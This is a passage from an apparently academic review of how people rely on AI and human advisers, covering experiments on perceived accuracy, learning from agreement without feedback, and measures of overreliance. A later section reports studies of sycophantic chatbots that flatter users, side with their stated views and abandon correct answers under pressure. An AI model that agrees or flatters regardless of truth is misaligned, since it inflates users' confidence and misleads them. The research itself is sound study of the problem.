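Horowitz and Kahn came closer to varying the appraisal itself. In some rounds they told participants that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in others that it was still in testing and training. The adviser was an AI system in both cases, so the descriptions differed only in the evidence they gave of its reliability.

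The better description raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points with an AI adviser and by about the same amount with a human one. These figures include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. The adviser's recommendation was right or wrong at random, so it should have disagreed about half the time. If almost all the switches came after disagreement, as in other experiments, the description raised switching in those rounds by a little over 3 points.

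The effect is small but hard to attribute to anything other than the description, which was chosen at random in each round. A single sentence about testing may barely change what someone thinks of an algorithm, so the result doesn't show how much a large change in opinion would matter. The sentence made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below the median, but it had a clear effect on those with more trust, perhaps because people who distrust AI also distrust claims that someone has tested it.

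In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) made a much larger change. Their 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, shown on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and each group knew its detector's accuracy.

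This design changed real accuracy and stated accuracy together, but the stated accuracy probably caused most of the effect. People can barely tell true statements from false ones, so they would have struggled to notice which verdicts were right.

Raising the detector's accuracy from near chance to 89% brought participants' verdicts about 5 points closer to its own on a 100-point scale. When the detector called an account a lie, participants' verdicts were nearer to "true" than its own by 17 points with the more accurate detector and 22 with the less accurate one. When it called an account true, their verdicts were nearer to "lie" by 3 points with the more accurate detector and 8 with the less accurate one.

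Loconte's team also asked participants how they compared with the detector, from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). The average was 6.51 with the poor detector and 5.95 with the good one, still slightly above the middle of the scale even though the good detector was right 89% of the time. Those who rated themselves higher also departed further from the detector's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34), but this question came after the task and has the same problem as the robot ratings.

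The change in accuracy affected both the appraisal and the behaviour, as the causal argument requires, but this doesn't show that the appraisal caused the change in behaviour. The results held when the researchers adjusted for how people compared themselves, and the average person, with the machine. If accuracy worked only by improving those opinions, the adjustment should have removed most of its effect. Perhaps two questions at the end of a task measure opinions too poorly for the adjustment to do this. Or people may have followed the stated figure without forming any wider impression of the detector.

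### Rejecting confident accusations

People moved further from the accurate detector's verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. If people simply gave a better machine more weight, we would expect them to have given this detector the most weight when it was most confident.

Part of this is arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the detector and always chose the middle of the scale would be about 45 points away from a very confident verdict and about 5 away from a hesitant one. That should apply equally to verdicts of "true" and "lie", but when Loconte and colleagues looked only at the size of the gap, it grew with the detector's confidence for lies and stayed about the same for truths. The reluctance to accept a confident accusation therefore seems to be real.

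The team suggest two reasons: people normally assume others are telling the truth, and wrongly calling someone a liar has bad social consequences. Participants in the drone-strike simulations behaved similarly when they resisted changing "ally" to "enemy". In both cases, the consequences of a machine error mattered as well as how good the machine seemed.

The reluctance made participants much less accurate than they could have been. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better detector scored 0.90 alone, while the people who used it scored 0.76.

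In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) varied how confident an AI system appeared and found that low confidence led users to reject even its accurate suggestions. People also found the system more useful when its confidence was high. Displayed confidence applies to individual recommendations, so neither this study nor the one on lie detection shows how people respond to a system they think is more intelligent overall.

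### Influence that appraisal doesn't explain

Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that a machine can affect people who don't think highly of it. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made large random errors. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

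People's estimates became more accurate after they worked with the correct algorithm and drifted in the direction of the bias after they worked with the biased one. The two changes were about equal in size relative to people's starting points, yet participants believed that the correct algorithm had influenced them much more. They apparently recognised which algorithm was better but still absorbed the other's errors.

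This is a different kind of influence from switching after a disagreement, so persuading people that a system is unintelligent may reduce how often they choose its answer without stopping them from picking up its habits.

Appraisals of an AI system can also result from the interaction they are supposed to explain. *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* tried to shape what people expected of an AI system before they used it. Those who thought it had a caring motive also rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job. Because this comparison is based on what people came to believe, confounding is again possible, and the outcome is a rating, not a decision. The study also found signs of a feedback loop in which a user and an AI system reinforce the user's initial picture of it. If so, appraisal and deference could each strengthen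 the other, and asking which one causes the other may be too simple.

### The experiment still to do

Existing experiments provide good evidence that people defer more when they expect a machine to be right more often, but they don't establish that a general impression of intelligence has the same effect. Someone may think a system is highly intelligent and still doubt that it can count. The closest attempt to test this is Colombatto and Fleming's Experiment 7, in which a good record made an algorithm seem more confident, but participants watched the algorithms and never had to choose whether to take their advice.

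A direct test could extend the proposed experiment on report writing and counting. One group would see only good reports and the other only bad ones. Both groups would estimate how well the system would count, rate its intelligence, and then receive identical advice on counting. If the group that saw good reports switched to the system's answers more often, but only as much as its higher expectations of accuracy would explain, perceived intelligence would matter only through expected accuracy. Any switching beyond that would mean that the impression of intelligence also had a separate effect.

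Such a study would have to be large. If the link Colombatto's team found is entirely causal, raising people's ratings by 25 points out of 100 should produce about 8 percentage points more reversals. Detecting that with 80% probability would take roughly 360 people in each group. But 25 points is a big change to produce in one session. If a demonstration raised ratings by only 5 points, reversals should increase by about 1.5 percentage points, and each group would need about 9,000 people.

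## How agreement changes the appraisal when answers are never checked

Outside experiments, most people form their opinion of a machine by using it, and they often never find out which of its answers were right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial or career advice may arrive late or depend on many other things.

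When answers are never checked, people can still compare the machine's answers with their own. Agreement makes the machine seem more competent, which makes its next agreement add more to their confidence. A mistake in their first judgement of the machine's competence therefore affects later judgements. The size of that mistake depends on how often the person is right and on whether the machine's errors are independent of theirs.

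### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose that a person is right with probability *a* and a machine with probability *m*, on questions with two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

g = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use the same formula for human advisers. Rearranging it gives the machine's accuracy:

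m = (g + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

If a person is right 70% of the time, agreement on 62% of questions implies that the machine is right 80% of the time, and agreement on 54% implies 60%. Even a perfect machine would agree with this person on only 70% of questions, because it would disagree whenever the person was wrong. A machine that agrees more often than that over a long run can't be judging independently, and must be making the same mistakes as the person or echoing their answers.

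Estimating a machine's accuracy from agreement is imprecise, because a machine that is right 80% of the time would agree with the person only 8 more times in 100 than one that is right 60% of the time. After 100 questions, an estimate of the better machine's accuracy based on agreement has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for someone who learns which answers were right. A person without feedback would need about nine times as many questions to be equally precise.

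If *a* is 50%, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. Someone who is guessing will agree with any independent machine about half the time, however good it is. People are most likely to consult a machine when they are unsure, which is also when they can learn least about its quality from its agreement.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people partly compensate for the lack of feedback by giving more weight to the cases where they feel sure. Suppose someone is trying to work out whether a machine is right 80% of the time or no better than a coin toss. If it contradicts an answer of which they are justifiably 95% sure, the odds that it is no better than a coin toss rise by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.06 if they are only 55% sure.

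In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard one of four recorded advisers. The software adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Their errors were independent of the participants' errors. Participants came to value the more accurate and better-calibrated advisers, even in the half of the sample who were never told whether their answers were right.

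Agreement can be a useful guide to an adviser's accuracy for people who are fairly good at a task and have an independent adviser. In later experiments, the advisers' errors were correlated with the participants', and trust developed differently depending on whether participants received feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung had predicted this, because people who judge advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their mistakes.

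### Overrating oneself

To use the formula, people need to know how often they themselves are right, and many overestimate it. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and uses an independent machine that is right 80% of the time. The two will agree on 56% of questions. The table shows what the person would conclude about the machine.

| How often the person thinks they are right | Accuracy they infer for the machine |
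|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 80% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 56% |

The overconfident person blames the machine for most disagreements, when most of the errors are their own. The same mistake makes a bad machine look better. A machine that is right 30% of the time would agree with this person on 46% of questions, and if they thought they were right 90% of the time, they would estimate its accuracy at 45%. Overconfidence pulls every estimate towards 50%, which makes it harder to tell good machines from bad ones.

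Overconfidence also makes it harder to notice when a machine is just echoing the user's answers. People who know they are right 60% of the time have reason to be suspicious when a machine agrees with clearly more than 60% of their answers, but people who think they are right 90% of the time will see nothing odd until agreement passes 90%.

Feeling sure of an answer is not always a reliable sign that it is right either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who were at least 90% confident in an answer were wrong 45% of the time. The figure is unusually high because the researchers chose questions that people find hard, but people don't normally know when they are facing such a question.

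### What participants could learn from 12 trials with a robot

The drone-strike simulations gave participants almost no chance to find out that the robot's advice was random. In the laboratory, participants' initial decisions were right 72.1% of the time, and the robot agreed with 6 of each participant's 12 decisions. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have agreed with about 63% of them, or between seven and eight of the 12.

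The chance of exactly six agreements is 22.6% with a random robot and 14.6% with the better one, so this result is only about 1.5 times as likely with the random robot. A participant who initially thought the two robots equally likely should have ended up 61% sure that they had the random one. Online, where initial decisions were right 65% of the time, the ratio was only about 1.2.

If the laboratory participants had been told whether the robot's answers were correct, they would have seen that it was right about six times out of 12. A robot that answers at random is about 15 times as likely to get that score as one that is right 80% of the time. Participants would have needed more than 70 trials to get equally strong evidence from agreement alone.

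The calculation treats all trials alike, and participants could have learned somewhat more by concentrating on the ones where they felt sure. But their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, so they can't have felt sure very often. The robots' average intelligence ratings of around 4 out of 5 probably reflect participants' initial expectations and how the robots looked and talked, much more than anything participants learned about the robots' accuracy.

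### Changing agreement without changing accuracy

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) directly tested whether agreement makes a machine seem competent. The 301 participants read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each wanted to see their date again. The experiment followed the two-step procedure, with a machine learning model as the adviser, and participants were never told whether the predictions were correct.

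People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 cases and mostly given the same answer to each. Lu and Yin created three models that were all right on exactly 70% of these cases but matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. To lower a model's agreement without changing its accuracy, they made it disagree with the majority equally often when the majority was right and when the majority was wrong. The three models then gave identical predictions on ten harder cases.

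Participants agreed with the three models on 45%, 67% and 90% of the first 20 cases. The more a model had agreed with them, the more accurate, competent and reliable they thought it was. When they disagreed with it on the ten later cases, they also switched to its answer more often. The difference between the models that agreed most and least was about half a standard deviation, and reliance rose whether the model was right or wrong.

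People were randomly assigned to models that differed only in how often they agreed with them, so this experiment is better evidence about cause than the ratings of robots or ChatGPT. Agreement raised both how highly people rated the model and how much they deferred to it, though the experiment doesn't prove that the higher ratings caused the deference.

Participants should have been most suspicious of the model they rated highest. The majority answer was right on 14 of the first 20 cases (70%), so someone who always gave that answer could expect an independent model to agree on at most 70% of them. The most agreeable model agreed with participants on 90%. Participants felt sure about these cases, so they presumably took the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

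In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 other people, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People told 80% then relied on the model more than those told 50%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a reliable overall effect. Those told 80% still considered a model more competent if it had agreed with them more often, but they switched to its answers slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

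Lu and Yin suspect that people began to doubt themselves when they had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be good. The formula supports this explanation, because it can also be used to estimate a person's accuracy from the model's. If a model is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the person's, someone who agrees with it on half of the cases should infer that they were only guessing, so they have good reason to switch to its answers in future. Someone who agrees with it on 80% of the cases should infer that they were almost always right, so they have hardly any reason to switch.

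The third experiment varied whether people had felt sure when the model agreed or disagreed with them. People relied less on a model that had contradicted them when they felt sure, but only if its agreements had also come when they felt sure. This result is more complicated than the formula suggests, and the evidence is weaker. Because the groups differed in how often they had agreed with the model, Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants. Dropping people after random assignment can create differences between groups.

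### When agreement raises confidence but not reliance

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment and found that agreement had little effect on reliance. The 493 participants they analysed predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The first phase had 15 cases. On the ten hard ones, the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer nine times, five times or once.

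In the second phase, people relied on the algorithm to a similar extent whichever group they had been in. Without outcome feedback, those who had seen five agreements switched about 9 percentage points more often than those who had seen one, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Those who had seen nine agreements switched no more often than those who had seen five.

Agreement had a clearer effect on people's opinion of themselves. Without feedback, participants who had seen five agreements were 0.38 points more confident in their own ability to predict, on a five-point scale, than those who had seen one. Nine agreements added perhaps another 0.17 points. Participants who received feedback showed no such effect.

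The two studies may differ because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard ones. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. When people do no better than guessing, a machine's agreement with them is almost no evidence of how accurate it is, so the participants had good reason not to rely on it more.

But the agreement was no better evidence of participants' own ability. The researchers had two algorithms that gave opposite predictions on the hard cases, and they showed whichever one produced the agreement or disagreement they needed. Participants still took agreement as a sign that they were good at the task. More confident people change their answers less often, so this may have cancelled out the effect of any improvement in their opinion of the algorithm.

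*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that people rated decision aids that made humanlike errors as more accurate and more useful than aids with the opposite pattern of errors. Compared with aids that made random errors, the only reliable difference was that people found the humanlike aids more predictable. Making the same mistakes as people may not improve a machine's ratings much, but failing on questions that people find easy probably lowers them.

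### Chatbots that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied what people learn about a chatbot when agreement can't help them. Each participant had five conversations with the chatbot. In the first four, it was helpful (right every time), mixed (right half the time) or unhelpful (wrong every time). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded people to switch answers.

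In the first two experiments, each participant had initially answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The chatbot agreed with two of the answers and disagreed with the other two, regardless of how accurate it was. With *a* and *g* both at 50%, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Participants also couldn't learn much by concentrating on the answers they felt sure about, because the researchers had picked questions that participants had answered very confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. They could therefore judge the chatbot's accuracy only from feedback and the content of the conversation.

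The table shows how often the adviser won people over on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's initial answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
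| 4, chatbot | Sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They trusted the helpful chatbot more than the unhelpful one, but the unhelpful one still persuaded 61% of them even after four wrong answers in a row. They were so unsure of their answer to the fifth question that about 40% might have switched by chance.

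Without feedback, 128 other students followed all three chatbots almost equally often. Since even the unhelpful chatbot persuaded 89% of the time, the helpful one had little room to do better. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by using a fifth question that participants had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so anyone who was persuaded switched to a wrong answer. Its 420 participants were also randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and a random half saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

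With feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded 67% of people and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded a larger share, but the difference is well within the range of chance and doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. With only 97 people in those two groups, the true difference could even be about 10 percentage points in the helpful chatbot's favour. That would still be much smaller than the 46-point gap with feedback.

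Hints were less persuasive than conversations but showed a similar pattern. With feedback, hints from a helpful source persuaded 25% of people and those from an unhelpful source 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People apparently used feedback to learn whether the adviser's answer was likely to be right, and they didn't need a conversation to do that.

### Why people relied on the chatbot from the start

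In Experiment 4, 83% of the people who disagreed with the chatbot on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the chatbot more as it proved itself. Over all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

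Participants' beliefs about machines probably don't explain much of this gap. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", and 53% of people with a human adviser thought it was an AI. They were about as likely to be persuaded as those who thought it was human. Most people with the chatbot recognised it as an AI, but the human and chatbot messages also differed greatly. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, against 13% for humans. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the chatbot in about 5%.

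The chatbot's success rate rose only from 83% on the first question to 90% on the fifth when it had a helpful record, a difference that could be chance. This comparison tends to understate any effect of the record, because the chatbot argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the fifth. In a fairer comparison, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%, though that result depended on which first conversations the researchers included. A good record may therefore help, but the chatbot was persuasive without one.

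### Noticing errors without losing trust

Some participants without feedback noticed that something was wrong. In Experiment 2, they thought the helpful chatbot had made incorrect statements less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. In Experiment 1, participants with feedback rated the unhelpful chatbot only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded most of them. A low opinion of an adviser doesn't always stop people from following it, particularly if they have no confidence in their own answer.

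People also resisted false claims without becoming more suspicious of the chatbot. In the Experiment 3 conversations without feedback, when the chatbot disagreed with people on the first four questions, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only wrong answers were just as easy to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

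This differs from Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can learn about advisers without feedback, but their participants were right about 70% of the time, while the students were close to guessing. Bad advice was also harder to spot in the students' task than in some others. Jones and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned without feedback which advisers were good. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong, but a wrong choice between two plausible answers is much harder to notice.

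The results may not apply to every use of a chatbot. Most participants were students, nobody earned more for being right, and each experiment consisted of five short conversations. Agreement would also be more informative on subjects that people know something about than it could be here. Still, the experiments show that people learn little from experience when they have no better source of information than the chatbot's own arguments.

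### Agreement without information

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them and avoid challenging their views. If a system agrees as readily when a user is wrong as when they are right, its agreement is no evidence either way and shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

A system may also be only partly sycophantic. Suppose the user is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time, and the machine, answering independently, would be right 80% of the time. On some share of questions, chosen at random, the machine repeats the user's answer instead.

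| Share of questions on which it repeats the user's answer | Actual reliability | Agreement with the user | Accuracy the user infers | What a confidence of 60% should become after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 56% | 57.5% | 86% |
| Half | 70% | 78% | 85% | 69% |
| All | 60% | 100% | more than 100% | 60% |

The half-sycophantic machine is less accurate than the independent one, but the user thinks it is much better. A user who believes it is right 85% of the time would raise their confidence from 60% to about 89% when it agrees, although only 69% is justified. They would probably notice a machine that always agreed, because its implied accuracy would be above 100%, but moderate sycophancy is harder to detect.

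The half-sycophantic machine contradicts the user only when it is answering independently, so its disagreement is as informative as the independent machine's. In both cases, a confidence of 60% should fall to 27%. A user who discounts the sycophantic machine's disagreement as well as its agreement would be ignoring the useful part of its advice.

### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one chatbot four personas. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and they gave the baseline no special instructions. On a benchmark that measures how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion, the objective persona did so 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%.

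Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four personas. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ reliably between personas, but those who talked to the objective persona were more likely to become less sure of their opinions than those who talked to the baseline.

This is consistent with the idea that disagreement lowers confidence, but it doesn't show that sycophancy made anyone overconfident, because the questions had no correct answers against which to measure confidence. With about 50 people per persona, the experiment could also have missed modest differences in how many opinions changed.

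Naveed and Fain also describe experiments by other researchers that found larger effects. In one by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In a technical task studied by Bo and colleagues, sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions.

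The topic may explain part of the difference. People in a personal conflict have a stake in being right and may be looking for support, whereas few people care as much about single-use plastics, another of Naveed and Fain's topics. The comparison also matters, because an ordinary chatbot that already sides with its users most of the time may affect them in much the same way as one instructed to be sycophantic.

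That would also fit how people rated the four personas. They found the objective one less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline, but neither sycophantic persona scored reliably higher than the baseline on any of these measures. Fogliato's team found their clearest differences between one agreement and five, with little change from five to nine. Contradiction may therefore lower people's opinion of a machine more than additional agreement raises it, though Lu and Yin's results give no clear sign that the effect of agreement levels off.

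Flattery may also add to a machine's influence. Jones and colleagues found that when a chatbot disagreed with participants, it was more likely to persuade them if it flattered them. The link remained when the researchers looked only at the chatbot's first message, before it could have responded to signs that the participant was being persuaded. However, they didn't assign flattery at random, and the newer chatbot in Experiment 4 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people far less than its predecessor.

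Sycophancy also undermines the obvious check of challenging an answer to see whether the machine changes it. Naveed and Fain tested this by repeatedly pressing each persona to accept a different answer to factual questions. Under this pressure, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. A user who keeps arguing with a system like the last one will nearly always get it to agree, and that agreement may make them more confident even though their own persistence produced it.

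## When reliance becomes overreliance

In the laboratory version of the drone-strike simulation, people reversed 58.3% of the decisions disputed by a robot that gave random advice. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants given advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT also reversed 58.3%, by coincidence. Accuracy on the disputed trials fell by 18.3 percentage points with the robot, while overall accuracy hardly changed with the supposed ChatGPT advice.

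A high reversal rate doesn't prove overreliance. The harm depends on how often people were initially right and which answers they gave up.

### What switching gains and loses

When there are two options, one side of every disagreement is right. Switching either corrects a mistake or throws away a right answer, so over a set of disagreements

change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × reversal rate when wrong) − (share initially right × reversal rate when right)

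In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, about 27.9% of first answers were wrong. Participants reversed roughly 72% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones. They therefore corrected about 20 mistakes and abandoned about 38 right answers in every 100 disagreements.

Colombatto's team don't report how many answer changes corrected a mistake and how many abandoned a right answer, but their averages allow an estimate. The advice was right 62.48% of the time and the participants 62.70%, so each side must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Final accuracy was 0.38 percentage points higher than initial accuracy. If people changed their answers only after a disagreement, their accuracy on the disputed trials rose by about 1 percentage point. By this estimate, they corrected about 30 mistakes and abandoned about 29 right answers in every 100 disagreements.

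A reversal rate of 58.3% was bound to do harm with the random robot. Only about 28 of every 100 disputed answers were wrong, so even someone who spotted every mistake would have had to give up 30 right answers to reach 58 reversals. About 50 of every 100 were wrong with the other adviser, so someone who spotted every mistake could have made the same number of reversals and gained 41 points.

Participants had some sense of when they were wrong. In the laboratory group, 53.8% of answers were correct after disagreement, compared with the 46% that would have been correct if participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. The same calculation gives 45% for the online experiment, but this can't reliably be compared with the reported 41.3% because of the inconsistency described earlier.

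### The break-even condition

Someone who always defers to a machine becomes more accurate only if the machine is right more often than they are in the cases where the two disagree. Overall accuracy is enough to check this. When a person and a machine give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the disagreements:

machine's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of disagreements × (how often the machine is right in them − how often the person is)

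Always deferring to a machine improves a person's accuracy if the machine is more accurate than the person on the same set of cases. This holds even if they share many mistakes or choose among more than two options. The random robot was right only 50% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the participants, so always deferring to it would have made them much less accurate. The supposed ChatGPT was almost exactly as accurate as the participants, so always deferring to it would have made almost no difference.

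Whether a user should defer to a system depends on how accurate each of them is at the kind of task at hand. For example, a user who counts correctly 70% of the time should not defer on counts to a hypothetical system that gets only 40% of them right, however good its reports are.

People who choose when to defer can sometimes benefit from a machine that is less accurate than they are, but only if they reverse their wrong answers at a sufficiently higher rate than their right ones. With the random robot, the rate for wrong answers had to be at least 2.6 times the rate for right answers, but it was only about 1.35 times. No sensible strategy could have reached 2.6, because a person who thought their first answer was probably wrong would have given the other one from the start.

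How much people should rely on a machine depends partly on whether its errors follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, they argue, people should always follow a machine that performs better than they do and never follow one that performs worse. If the errors are systematic, a person and a machine together may do better than either would alone. For example, a user might learn that a system miscounts long lists and defer to it only on short ones.

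### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance on AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice, and 8 report how often people switch answers. The usual measure of overreliance counts people as overreliant if they are wrong, hear the same wrong answer from the machine and keep it, even though the advice didn't change their decision.

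Schemmer's team exclude the cases where person and machine agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that people corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. With two options, RAIR is the reversal rate when the person was wrong, and RSR is 100% minus the reversal rate when they were right.

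The team tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI system was correct on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the low RAIR as a sign of serious underreliance and the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. An RSR of 71.87% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. Someone who ignored the reviews and switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored about the same. Subtracting the rate of switching to wrong advice from the rate of switching to correct advice helps show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The difference was 1.5 points in this group and 8.3 in another group,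 for whom the system highlighted the words behind its verdict.

The table shows these measures for the two experiments with a reversal rate of 58.3%. Several figures are estimates from published averages. "Accuracy with initial disagreement" is the share of disputed cases in which the final answer is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses this measure.

| Disputed trials only | Random robot, laboratory | Supposed ChatGPT |
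|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 50% |
| RAIR | 72% | 60% |
| RSR | 47% | 43% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 53.8% | 51% |
| Change in accuracy | −18.3 points | +1 point |

People with the random robot scored higher on RAIR, RSR and final accuracy, yet they were the group that the advice made less accurate. They had started with more right answers, so they had more to lose. None of the three measures includes people's starting accuracy, so a study that reports only those measures can't show whether the advice did harm.

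A single combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because if a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

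### Following the machine in the wrong cases

People can follow a machine about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues separate this fault from following the machine too often or too rarely. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this decision-maker would follow the machine when it disagrees with the person. Anyone who follows it more often than that is overrelying.

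Suppose a user and the imaginary system disagree about 60 claims in reports and 40 counts. The system is right about 80% of these claims and 30% of these counts.

| Strategy | Follows on claims | Follows on counts | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 |
| Always follow | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Follow 80 times, in the best cases | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 |
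| Follow 80% of each kind | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 56 |
| Follow 60% of each kind | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 |

A user who follows 80% of each kind gets 20 fewer right answers than the ideal. Overreliance accounts for 8 of these, because following the system in 80 cases gives at most 68 right answers, even if the user chooses the best cases. Guo's team call this reliance loss. The other 12 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the system in the wrong cases. The user in the last row follows the system as often as the ideal decision-maker and so has no reliance loss, but gets the fewest right answers.

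Guo's team used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI system's help. The system's explanations had not improved people's performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the system too much. People did follow it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis exaggerates this kind of loss because it gives the ideal decision-maker more knowledge than anyone could have, but Guo's team report the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

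They also point out that counting errors can suggest the wrong remedy. In an invented example, a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user rejects its advice in 5 of those 90 and accepts it in 9 of the 10 where it is wrong. Most of the user's 14 errors look like overreliance. But the user is right only 86% of the time and would reach 90% by following the machine every time, so more reliance would help.

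In the ChatGPT experiment, the person and the adviser were equally accurate, so someone who couldn't tell whose answer was better would have done equally well at any rate of switching. It therefore makes little sense to call the 58.3% switching rate too high or too low. At least one of the two was right on about 82% of all trials, but participants ended up right on 63%. Nobody could have picked the right side every time, but almost all of the shortfall came from switching or not switching in the wrong cases.

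### A reasonable belief in a random machine

A person might be 60% sure of an answer and have good reason to think that a machine is right 80% of the time. When the machine disagrees, they switch to its answer, as an ideal reasoner would. But the machine is in fact answering at random. The person has overrelied on it if the standard is the machine's actual performance, but not if the standard is what they could reasonably believe.

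The simplest outcome-based standard grades each decision by whether the advice was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it. The paper asks whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment fails. It also describes two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation from a system. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under this standard following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

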